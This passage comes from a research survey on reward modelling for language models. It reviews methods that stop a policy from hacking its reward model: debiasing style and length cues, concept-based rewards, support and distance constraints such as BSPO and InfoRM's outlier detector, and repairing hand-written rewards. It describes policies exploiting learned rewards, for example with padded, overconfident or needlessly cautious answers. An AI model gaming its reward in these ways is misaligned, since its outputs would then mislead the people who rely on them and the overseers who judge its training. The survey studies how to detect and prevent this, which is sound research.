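Some ties increase reliance on the cue, because even a strong push can go in the wrong direction once the rest of the policy adjusts. Moya and colleagues calculate each tie's expected effect and pick those that should reduce reliance most. This is the best choice for small changes to the policy, but it requires knowing the spurious features and how the training loss curves around the current policy. Another rule picks the ties with the largest $|m|$, which requires only running the policy and its reference model. They prove that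 this is the best rule based on $m$ alone if the differences within ties follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the original data. They report that their selection rules matched the benefit of random ties while using fewer ties.

Training on ties can only push a reward towards scoring the padded and unpadded versions of an answer equally. If people dislike padding, this is a mistake, because the reward should score the padded version lower.

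Wang and colleagues instead change how much each existing comparison counts. They sample many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model. If versions with a lower loss on a comparison also tend to have a lower loss on a benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should improve the benchmark score. They estimate this effect for every comparison, solve for the weights that should produce a chosen change in several benchmark losses, and retrain the model with those weights.

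Their main test used Gemma 2 9B and RM-Bench, which has easy, normal and hard pairs of answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs, while both answers in normal pairs have the same style. The researchers chose weights to make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
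|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

Lower accuracy on easy pairs is acceptable, because a reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three parts. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles didn't improve, so the new weights reduced the influence of style without making the model better at judging content. RM-Bench was both the target and the main test. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which the researchers held back as a check. A more detailed target with 15 separate losses raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

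Developers can also use the weights to trace side effects. The first set of weights badly hurt performance on safety questions that a model should answer, and the researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs. Weights computed with the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked for a Llama model.

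### When another cue takes over

After developers block one cue, a policy may raise its reward through another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) argue that this happens because unwanted cues are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality.

Removing one cue from the reward can strengthen or weaken the policy's shift toward another, depending on how the two are correlated. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length and its confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average, and the two have a correlation of −0.5. If both features are normally distributed, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\tau = 1$ raises average length and confidence by 0.5 each. If developers remove length from the reward, the new policy lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, twice as much as before. With a correlation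 of +0.5, removing length would instead reduce the increase in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in a trained policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. Several measures changed as the penalty rose from 0 to 8.

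| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, and flattery showed no statistically significant change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage to both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which makes the answers sound more confident.

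The results don't establish that the shift to confidence made the policy less accurate, since shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps a small model recall a fact. Subtracting a penalty per token also differs from methods like DIR, which try to remove the effect of length from the reward model itself. Li and colleagues tested a per-token penalty too, and it lowered one policy's average benchmark score by 1.5 points and raised the other's by 0.9.

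To decide whether a correction has worked, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained before it with the policy trained after it.

| True reward | Other unwanted cues stay the same | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score based on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The proof holds the reward model and the test answers fixed and changes only the reference policy. In the example above, changing the correlation between length and confidence in that policy reverses the effect on confidence but leaves every score on the fixed answers unchanged.

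They also prove that measuring the true reward and all the unwanted cues in both policies makes the distinction possible. This follows almost directly from the definitions in the table, and few developers can measure either completely. Still, the practical advice is to train a policy or use best-of-$n$ sampling and then check more than the blocked cue.

Overcorrection is likely when people want some of what the correction removes. If a patient needs the extra detail in a longer answer, subtracting the effect of length lowers the score for that detail. A weaker correction may do less damage, but it still can't separate useful detail from padding.

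Lamparth and colleagues reexamined a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of general questions. That figure pools answers to different questions, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling compares answers to the same question. Within questions, four of the corrected models tended to give *shorter* answers higher rewards, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five still tended to give longer answers higher rewards after the correction, and best-of-$n$ accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them.

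They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five showed the true reward falling in some setting, including two where the fall appeared only in their own re-evaluation. Another 12 reported improvements in trained policies but didn't measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The rest didn't measure the effect on the true reward in trained policies.

### Blocking several cues together

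If blocking length alone can strengthen flattery, developers could block both. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that responses siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model with a separate DIR penalty for each cue. In the data for the table, 40% of the pairs contained the flattering phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen answer. The last column shows accuracy when the rejected answer contains the phrase.

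| Blocked cues | Hard pairs on RM-Bench | Correlation between length and reward | Flattery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length | 44.3% | 0.42 | not compared |
| Flattery | not compared | not compared | 88.6% |
| Both | 46.9% | 0.44 | 84.4% |

Blocking both cues improved every measure over the standard model, so a reward model can become less sensitive to two cues at once. However, blocking both controlled each cue less well than a penalty aimed at that cue alone. The best result on hard pairs was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

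This experiment gives only weak evidence against substitution. The comparison doesn't show whether blocking length alone made the reward model more likely to reward flattery. It also tests reward models on fixed answers, not the policies they would produce, and doesn't measure confidence. Even in a trained policy, measuring length, flattery and confidence would not reveal reliance on an unmeasured fourth cue.

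### Who decides that a cue is unwanted

All of these methods depend on someone's view of what shouldn't matter. Developers name the cue in DIR and CARD. When using ties, they choose a change that supposedly leaves quality the same, and Wang and colleagues rely on the judgement of the people who designed RM-Bench. CausalRM and the version of CARD's theorem for unknown cues don't require anyone to name the cue, but they infer what matters from the judges' choices, which may share a bias.

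Preference labels alone often can't show whether people value a feature or whether it merely accompanies something they value, and the answer may depend on the situation. For example, "Yes, you are right" is useful confirmation if the user is right about warfarin, but flattery if not. Li and colleagues treat a 50% preference for lists as ideal when the content is identical, but someone following six steps for taking a medicine may find a list easier to use.

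Developers can ask intended users some of these questions by showing them the same answer with and without the cue. If 60% of users prefer the version with a list, 200 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish this from an even split. If patients prefer lists and pharmacists don't, someone still has to decide whether the reward should depend on who is asking.

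## Scoring responses only through named concepts

With a concept bottleneck, developers list the attributes, or concepts, that may affect a response's reward, such as correctness or helpfulness. The reward model predicts a score for each concept, then computes the reward from those scores alone. The methods in the previous section instead rely on developers naming what shouldn't affect the reward. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, and most research since then has dealt with images.

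An information bottleneck limits how much information about an answer a representation keeps, but doesn't determine what that information describes. With a limit of 2 bits, the representation could describe the answer's accuracy, its length or a mixture of the two. A concept bottleneck assigns each number in the representation to a named concept and usually trains it on labels for that concept, but doesn't limit how much other information the number can carry.

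### Scoring the two warfarin answers

Suppose the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the answer's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that concept matters for this question.

| Concept | Short answer | Long answer | Weight | Effect on the short answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | +2.8 |
| Detail | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.6 |
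| Readability | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The short answer gets a reward of 4.3 and the long one 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference of 2.3 gives the short answer a 91% chance of being preferred.

If the reward model misses the drug interaction and gives the long answer 0.9 for correctness, the long answer leads by 0.5. A pharmacist can spot the wrong score and correct it, which restores the original result. But if the model learned its weights from hurried judges, those weights might be 1 for correctness and 3 for detail. The long answer would then lead by 1 even with accurate concept scores, and developers would need to change the weights.

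### Buying concept labels

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, build a reward model of this kind. A language model, Llama 2 7B, turns each question and answer into a vector. A small network uses this vector to predict a mean and a variance for each of ten concept scores, including correctness, helpfulness, verbosity and safety. Another small network sets the weight of each concept based on the question.

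Training requires preference labels and concept labels. A concept label records which of two answers is better on one concept, for example which is more correct. Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the algorithm chooses both the pair and the concept to ask about. It picks the labels with the highest expected information gain, 320 at a time, and retrains the model after each batch. (The formula in the paper has its two terms in the wrong order and would favour the least informative labels, but this is presumably a misprint.)

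The researchers compared this rule with three others on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly, rose fastest under expected information gain, followed by a rule that combined a concept's influence on the reward with its variance. Picking the concepts with the highest variance differed little from random selection, possibly because, as with whole comparisons, uncertain answers aren't always informative.

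Preference accuracy was about the same under all four rules. The method therefore reduced the number of concept labels needed for a given concept accuracy, but not the number of preference labels needed to predict preferences. The selection rule ignores the weights, which may partly explain this result, since it could select many readability labels even if readability barely affects the reward.

In this experiment, GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of its concept ratings, so no people labelled the data. The researchers didn't compare the model with an ordinary reward model or use it to train a policy.

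Extra concept labels brought little or no improvement with vectors from the newer Llama 3 8B. Laguna and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback was in Llama 3's training data. Newer language models may also represent qualities like correctness more clearly, which would make concept labels less useful as models improve.

### Prompted concept scores

Developers can use an existing language model to score each concept, which avoids buying concept labels. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did this for 13 concepts, such as factuality and having enough detail, and added the answer's length as a 14th feature. They then used logistic regression to learn one weight per feature from human comparisons.

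With so few weights to learn, a small dataset may be enough. The researchers trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of comparisons and checked whether each pair gave similar scores. The concept-based models agreed consistently when trained on about 500 or more comparisons, while ordinary reward models still disagreed at 500. However, two models can agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same concept scores.

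Other tests suggest that the scores were also useful. In a simulation with a gold reward model, best-of-$n$ sampling led to less reward hacking with the concept-based models. Go and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers and had another AI system, Claude 2, compare it with a random answer from the same set. On one dataset, the selected answer won 74% of the time with the concept-based model and 59% with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. On the other dataset, the rates were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

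The learned weights also show what the judges rewarded. When GPT-3.5 scored the concepts, sufficient detail had a weight of 0.235 and factuality had 0.187. Such a model could score the long warfarin answer higher, and developers could see why from the weights.

### Reward trees

A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "never fly below this altitude". *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses reward trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to named features. For example, a tree might first test whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude and then whether it is within a certain distance of another aircraft. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed reward.

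The algorithm first estimates an overall score for each flight from the preferences. It then adds the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, and repeats this until no single rule helps or the tree reaches a size limit. A leaf's reward is the average score of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there. Finally, the algorithm removes rules that contribute too little.

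The researchers chose 30 features with help from aerospace engineers and collected 1,000 simulated preferences for each of three flying tasks. The resulting trees had about 20 leaves. On a scale where 0% means flying as well as a policy trained on the true reward and 100% means flying at random, the trees' median losses were 12%, 4% and 5%. Neural networks lost at most 1.4%. Both methods still worked with a quarter of the preferences, so the trees didn't clearly need fewer preferences than the networks.

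The tree can use irrelevant features even when the list includes the right ones. The best tree for chasing another aircraft correctly penalised flying below an altitude of 50, but it also used features that did not affect the simulated judge's reward. Bewley and colleagues could see these rules and trace each leaf's reward back to particular preferences, which is hard to do with a neural network.

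### Reasons given with each comparison

Judges can also say which concept decided their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which features mattered and treats the others as unimportant. It then swaps the unimportant features between the two options and keeps the label, which creates training pairs without extra judgements. If a pharmacist says accuracy decided the warfarin comparison, the method could add a pair in which the accurate answer is the longer one. But the new label may be wrong if the pharmacist also cared about something they didn't mention.

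*Tell me why* (2024) asks judges to mark which parts of a recording were better or worse. Marking takes more effort per comparison, but in tests with a simulated judge it reduced the total number of interactions needed. The tests therefore don't show whether the method saves human time.

The method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, called ReCouPLe, changes how the reward model explains each preference. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. If $\phi$ is the reward model's representation of a clip, the part that lies along the reason is

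$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi.$$

Training uses this part to predict the preference. The stricter of two versions also trains the remaining part to give both clips the same reward, so that the remaining part can't explain the choice.

In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested whether the reward model still ranked the clips correctly. Accuracy was 60% without reasons, 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, and 82% with reasons for all of them. Using the reasons only as an extra prediction target gave 62%, so making the preference depend on the reason mattered.

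Every simulated judge in this task gave the same reason, that the cube was larger, which effectively told the model what to look for. In a harder test with four different reasons and misleading background colours, accuracy after the colours were swapped was 79% with ReCouPLe and 37% without reasons.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of routes in an off-road driving simulator and choose reasons for their preferences, such as "shorter path" or "safe clearance". The reward model learned to predict both the preferences and the reasons, but it didn't compute the reward from the reasons. The researchers also tested a penalty that discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

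The table shows how often the trained policy reached the goal without a collision and how often three people preferred its routes in a blind test. In each cell, the first number is for a low weight on the learned reward and the second is for a higher weight.

| What the reward model trained on | Success rate | Preferred in the blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
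| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences, with the penalty | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Preferences and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences improved results, but the penalty did at least as well without extra labels. Adding reasons to the penalty gave mixed results. Nayak and colleagues didn't vary the number of comparisons, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasons reduce the number needed.

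### When the list leaves something out

Suppose people want an answer about warfarin to suggest asking a pharmacist, but no concept covers this. Two answers that differ only in this respect will get the same reward if each concept score measures only what its name describes. More preference labels can't fix this unless developers add a concept for it.

The experiments by Laguna and colleagues and by Bewley and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because their simulated preferences depended only on features in the list.

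Image tests suggest that restricting a model to a limited list of concepts reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) reports that standard concept models correctly identified 64–76% of the birds in one dataset, compared with 92% for an unrestricted model. On a dataset of animals, the concept models scored 84–88% and the unrestricted model 89%. Some of the gap may come from wrong concept scores rather than missing concepts.

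Lists of concepts for judging text also seem to leave things out. Go and colleagues found that adding length to their 13 hand-written concepts helped on one dataset. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) generated features automatically and matched the results of Go and colleagues' list with the same number of features. Larger automatic lists did better. The extra features may have captured things people value, but may also have captured judges' habits, such as choosing longer answers.

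A more flexible model doesn't necessarily make up for a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on images of robots after leaving out a known concept. One type of model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, still encoded the missing concept but made little use of it.

*AnyBottle* (2026) looks for missing concepts by comparing the concept model with an unrestricted one. Where they disagree, it adds the concept that best explains the concept model's failures. It produced shorter concept lists than other methods that don't need concept labels, while staying close to the unrestricted model's performance on six image and two text datasets. For a reward model, someone would still have to check each proposed concept, because the method may propose length as a concept if the unrestricted model favours long answers.

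### When concept scores carry other information

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score contains information beyond what its name suggests. Suppose two answers are equally correct and should both score 0.8, but the model gives the longer one 0.85. With a weight of 4 on correctness, that difference gives the longer answer a 55% chance of winning. If the judges favour long answers, the leak improves the model's predictions. Setting the weight on verbosity to zero wouldn't remove the leak, because the information about length is in the correctness score.

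High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, since the model can still identify the more correct answer in most pairs. Developers can test for it by checking whether padding an answer changes its correctness score.

Leakage depends partly on how developers train the model. According to earlier work that Galliamov and colleagues cite, models tend to encode more extra information when they learn concepts and final predictions together than when they learn them independently. Laguna and colleagues train both together and acknowledge the risk of leakage, but they don't measure it. Go and colleagues take the concept scores from a fixed language model, so the preference labels can't change them, but that model may still rate long answers as more factual.

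Galliamov and colleagues combine the two kinds of bottleneck by penalising the information that concept scores contain about the input. They report substantially less leakage in image models. Accuracy improved on the bird dataset, while results on the animal dataset were mixed. In a reward model, this penalty could still leave information about response length in the correctness score, for the same reason other information bottlenecks can.

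Concept labels can also be wrong. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that mislabelled concepts reduced the performance of image models by 25% in some cases. If an AI judge overlooks the warfarin interaction, a correctness score trained on its labels will miss it too. A pharmacist's time may therefore be best spent checking correctness labels, leaving readability to cheaper judges.

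## Constraints drawn from observed behaviour

A reward model learns from judgements of a limited set of answers, but during policy training it must score many answers that nobody has judged. The previous three sections described ways to make those scores more reliable. Developers can also accept that some scores will be wrong and use a record of behaviour to decide which to trust. The record may contain the reference model's answers, the answers that judges compared, or the actions of a policy that people already accept.

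The reasoning behind such constraints is pessimistic. Training favours answers with high scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose 100 unfamiliar answers are all worth 0, and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 for familiar answers, the highest score among 100 that are also worth 0 will be about 1.25. An unconstrained policy will therefore shift towards unfamiliar answers even when they are no better.

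### What the KL penalty makes expensive

The KL penalty from the first section uses the reference model as its record. During reinforcement learning, developers usually apply it to each token (a word or part of a word) as the policy writes. If $s_t$ is the question plus the answer so far and $a_t$ is the next token, writing that token costs the policy

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

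The reward model gives its score only at the last token. The token penalties over a whole answer add up, on average, to $\tau$ times the KL divergence.

A token that the reference model never writes would carry an infinite penalty. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the penalty rules out no token, but it discourages rare ones. If the reference model begins its answer to the warfarin question with "No" 1% of the time, and a policy has learned to do so 90% of the time, the policy incurs a penalty of $\log 90$, or 4.5 nats, each time it begins with "No".

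Padding an answer can add less KL divergence from the reference model than correcting it. Suppose that after a complete answer the reference model stops 90% of the time and adds another paragraph 10% of the time. A policy that always adds the paragraph incurs a divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, by continuing. If it then writes the paragraph as the reference model would, the remaining tokens add none. Producing the correct first word adds about twice as much divergence as the padding.

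Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that the penalty ignores where the reward model is reliable. Even if the judges had compared thousands of answers that begin with "No", and the reward model scored such answers accurately as a result, the policy would still incur a penalty of 4.5 nats. Making the penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model can't score accurately also keeps it from good answers that the reward model can.

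### Staying within the answers that judges saw

Dai and colleagues' alternative, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses the preference data as its record of observed behaviour. A token counts as supported if it could have come next in the answers that the reward model was trained on. An answer with one or more unsupported tokens counts as unsupported. A supported answer isn't necessarily good, because the data include the answers that judges rejected.

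Taken literally, this constraint would allow only the answers in the dataset, since almost every long answer is new. Dai and colleagues therefore train a language model, ScoreLM, to estimate which answers might have appeared there. ScoreLM is also the reward model, so it learns to predict both the preference labels and the text of the compared answers. Learning to predict the text as well had almost no effect on how well it predicted preferences. A token is unsupported if ScoreLM gives it a probability below 0.0001.

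To check whether support indicates reliable scores, the researchers trained policies with no KL penalty and paired each policy answer with the initial model's answer to the same question. They then checked whether the reward model and a gold reward model preferred the same answer in each pair. Over three runs, the two reward models agreed on 72–76% of pairs with supported answers and 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones.

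Two other things could contribute to that gap. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so they also tended to come from policies that had exploited the reward model for longer. The gold model was itself trained on 57,000 comparisons, so an answer unlike the smaller model's training data may also have been unlike the gold model's.

BSPO acts on the policy's *value* estimates, the predictions of how much reward will follow from each point in an answer. Ordinary training estimates the value of a token $a$ written after text $s$ by adding the immediate reward to the average value of what the policy would write next. BSPO changes this rule for unsupported tokens:

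$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported,}\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward, and $Q_{\min}$ is a lower bound on what the policy could earn, set to −15 in the main experiments.

Suppose the policy is choosing between three tokens. Two are supported and lead to rewards of 3 and 1. The third is unsupported and leads to an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 9. If the policy picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the ordinary value of this point in the answer is 3.6, and training would push the policy towards the third token. BSPO assigns the third token a value of −15, which lowers the value of this point to −1.2. The policy learns to avoid the third token and, temporarily, the wording that leads to this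 choice. Once it has dropped the third token and picks the other two in the same proportion as before, the value is 2.25, the same as ordinary training would give that policy.

Dai and colleagues prove this last property in general. For a policy that writes only supported tokens, BSPO leaves the values of all supported tokens unchanged, whereas a KL penalty changes the reward for these tokens too. They also prove that repeated updates improve the policy until it is the best one that stays within the support. The proof assumes exact values and a policy that always takes the best available token. More importantly, the final policy is best only according to the learned reward, so if the reward model wrongly rates a supported answer highest, training will converge on that answer under these assumptions.

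In the main experiments, a gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 comparisons to train reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three, ahead of a KL penalty and two methods that combine four reward models. Its gold score kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with various KL penalties had begun to get worse. When 15% of the labels were wrong, every method did worse, but BSPO stayed ahead.

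Another test used GPT-4o in place of people. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| Method | After 79 training steps | After 158 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The unconstrained policy got worse while its learned reward kept rising, but BSPO continued to improve. The test did not compare BSPO with a policy that had a KL penalty, the comparison that matters most to developers who already use one.

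The cut-off for support affects the results somewhat. Values from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well, but progress was slower at 0.001 and 0.0000001. A high cut-off can exclude ordinary writing, because the chance that an answer contains an excluded token grows with its length. If excluded tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a 200-token answer drawn from the data's own distribution has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

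### Distance in the reward model's representation

Two answers can mean the same thing but share few words, so staying close to a record of tokens may be the wrong constraint. Miao and colleagues, who developed the InfoRM reward model, instead measure how familiar an answer is in InfoRM's compressed representation. Their penalty is called information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL).

They first run the reference model's answers through InfoRM and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting vectors. For a new answer with representation $z$, the Mahalanobis distance is

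$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

and the policy trains on the learned reward minus $\gamma D(z)$, where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance depend on how much the reference model's answers normally vary. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. An answer that differs from the average by 2 in only the first dimension is one standard deviation away, so its distance is 1. The same difference in only the second dimension is four standard deviations, so the distance is 4. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the best value in the researchers' tests, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4.

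This distance also appears in a more formal kind of pessimism. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the representation's dimensions, and the labels narrow the true weights down to a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$. Being pessimistic means scoring each answer with the worst weights in that region. Ignoring the mean for simplicity, the result is

$$\min_\theta\, \theta^\top z = \hat\theta^\top z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},$$

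where $B$ sets the size of the region. If both steps in the example raise the estimated reward by 2 and $\sqrt{B}$ is 0.5, the first keeps 1.5 of its gain and the second keeps nothing. The labels say little about the weight on a dimension in which the compared answers hardly differed, so a large gain from that dimension is the least certain.

Miao and colleagues describe IBL as theoretically equivalent to this, but the equivalence depends on assumptions that their experiments don't meet. The proof assumes a linear reward, but InfoRM uses a small neural network. It also assumes that the compared answers come from the reference model, but the experiments used Anthropic's preference data to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, whose answers are not in that data. Finally, the penalty in the proof shrinks as labels accumulate, roughly halving when the number of labels quadruples, while in practice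 developers choose $\gamma$.

The experiments compared policies trained on InfoRM using IBL, a KL penalty or neither. On Llama 2 7B, the policy trained with IBL won 28.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone on helpfulness prompts, tied 47.6% and lost 24.2%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 39.2%, tied 44.5% and lost 16.3%.

| Policy | Helpful, against InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, against InfoRM alone | Helpful, against InfoRM with KL penalty | Harmlessness, against InfoRM with KL penalty |
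|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

IBL improved most on InfoRM alone on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM still showed some reward hacking late in training, but it was only slightly better there than a KL penalty. On helpful prompts, where InfoRM alone showed little hacking, IBL added little to InfoRM but easily beat the KL penalty. The KL penalty seems to have limited improvement on these prompts, which fits the complaint that it penalises even harmless changes. Each policy trained on both kinds of prompt together, so a penalty strong enough for one kind may have been too strong for the other.

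### Using the distance as a detector

Developers can use the same distance to detect when a policy has started to exploit the reward model. If the reference answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, a reference answer has a 61% chance of being at least as far out as the first answer and a 0.03% chance of being at least as far out as the second. With a cut-off of $p < 0.01$, or a distance of about 3, the test flags only the second.

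Miao and colleagues call the flagged share of a policy's answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP. The test should flag about 1% of the reference model's own answers by chance. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained on a standard reward model. On two sets of prompts, stopping training when MOP indicated a problem gave a better Llama 2 policy than a KL penalty did. The test needs no new labels and little computation.

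A change in one dimension is hard to detect when there are many. With 128 dimensions, a typical reference answer has a distance of about 11.3, and the cut-off is about 13. The test would flag an answer that is ordinary in 127 dimensions only if it lay more than six standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one. Miao and colleagues first transform the representations to make outliers stand out, and they drop extreme reference answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better. Both steps may help detection, but they also mean the chance rate may not be exactly 1%.

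The evidence that flagged answers are hacked comes from GPT-4, which labelled an answer as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the point. Across four models and 15 datasets, the answers with these labels lay far from the reference answers, while the policy's other answers did not. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons in the table above, so any kind of flaw it overlooks would be missing from both the hacking labels and the win rates. The long warfarin answer is fluent, relevant and not overcautious, so it would probably pass all three criteria despite its dangerous error.

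Policies trained with IBL have low MOP, but this is weak evidence that they hack less, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP measures. The method also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM's representation, Euclidean and cosine distances didn't separate hacked answers from normal ones.

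### Repairing a hand-written reward

For some tasks, people can write a reward that is nearly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from such a reward and uses preferences to correct it where it fails. The paper tests PBRR on four simulated tasks.

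| Task | What goes wrong with the hand-written reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | It leaves out the political cost, so the policy keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real-world strategies |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | It puts the cost of treatment first, so the policy sacrifices the patient's health | Imitates a few expert demonstrations |
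| Driving a group of autonomous cars | It pays for average speed, so the cars block a slip road to keep others off the motorway | Imitates a few human drivers |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Standing at the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the policy stops watering them all | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

PBRR adds a learned correction $g$ to the hand-written reward and repeats four steps.

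1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record how this policy and the reference policy behave.
3. Ask a judge to compare one recording from each.
4. Update $g$ to fit the answers collected so far.

The reference policy makes the comparisons informative. If the trained policy blocks the slip road and the reference policy drives normally, a judge's choice between them reveals the error. Two recordings of the trained policy might both show a blocked slip road, in which case the choice would not reveal it.

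Different corrections to the reward can fit the same labels equally well but rank other behaviour differently. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to blocking the slip road and 4 to the reference policy's mediocre driving, but the judge prefers the mediocre driving. Raising the mediocre driving to 12 or lowering the blocking to 2 would put the mediocre driving 2 points ahead, giving the judge's choice a predicted probability of 88%. Good driving, which neither recording shows, scores 7 under the hand-written reward. It ranks below mediocre driving after the first correction and highest after the second.

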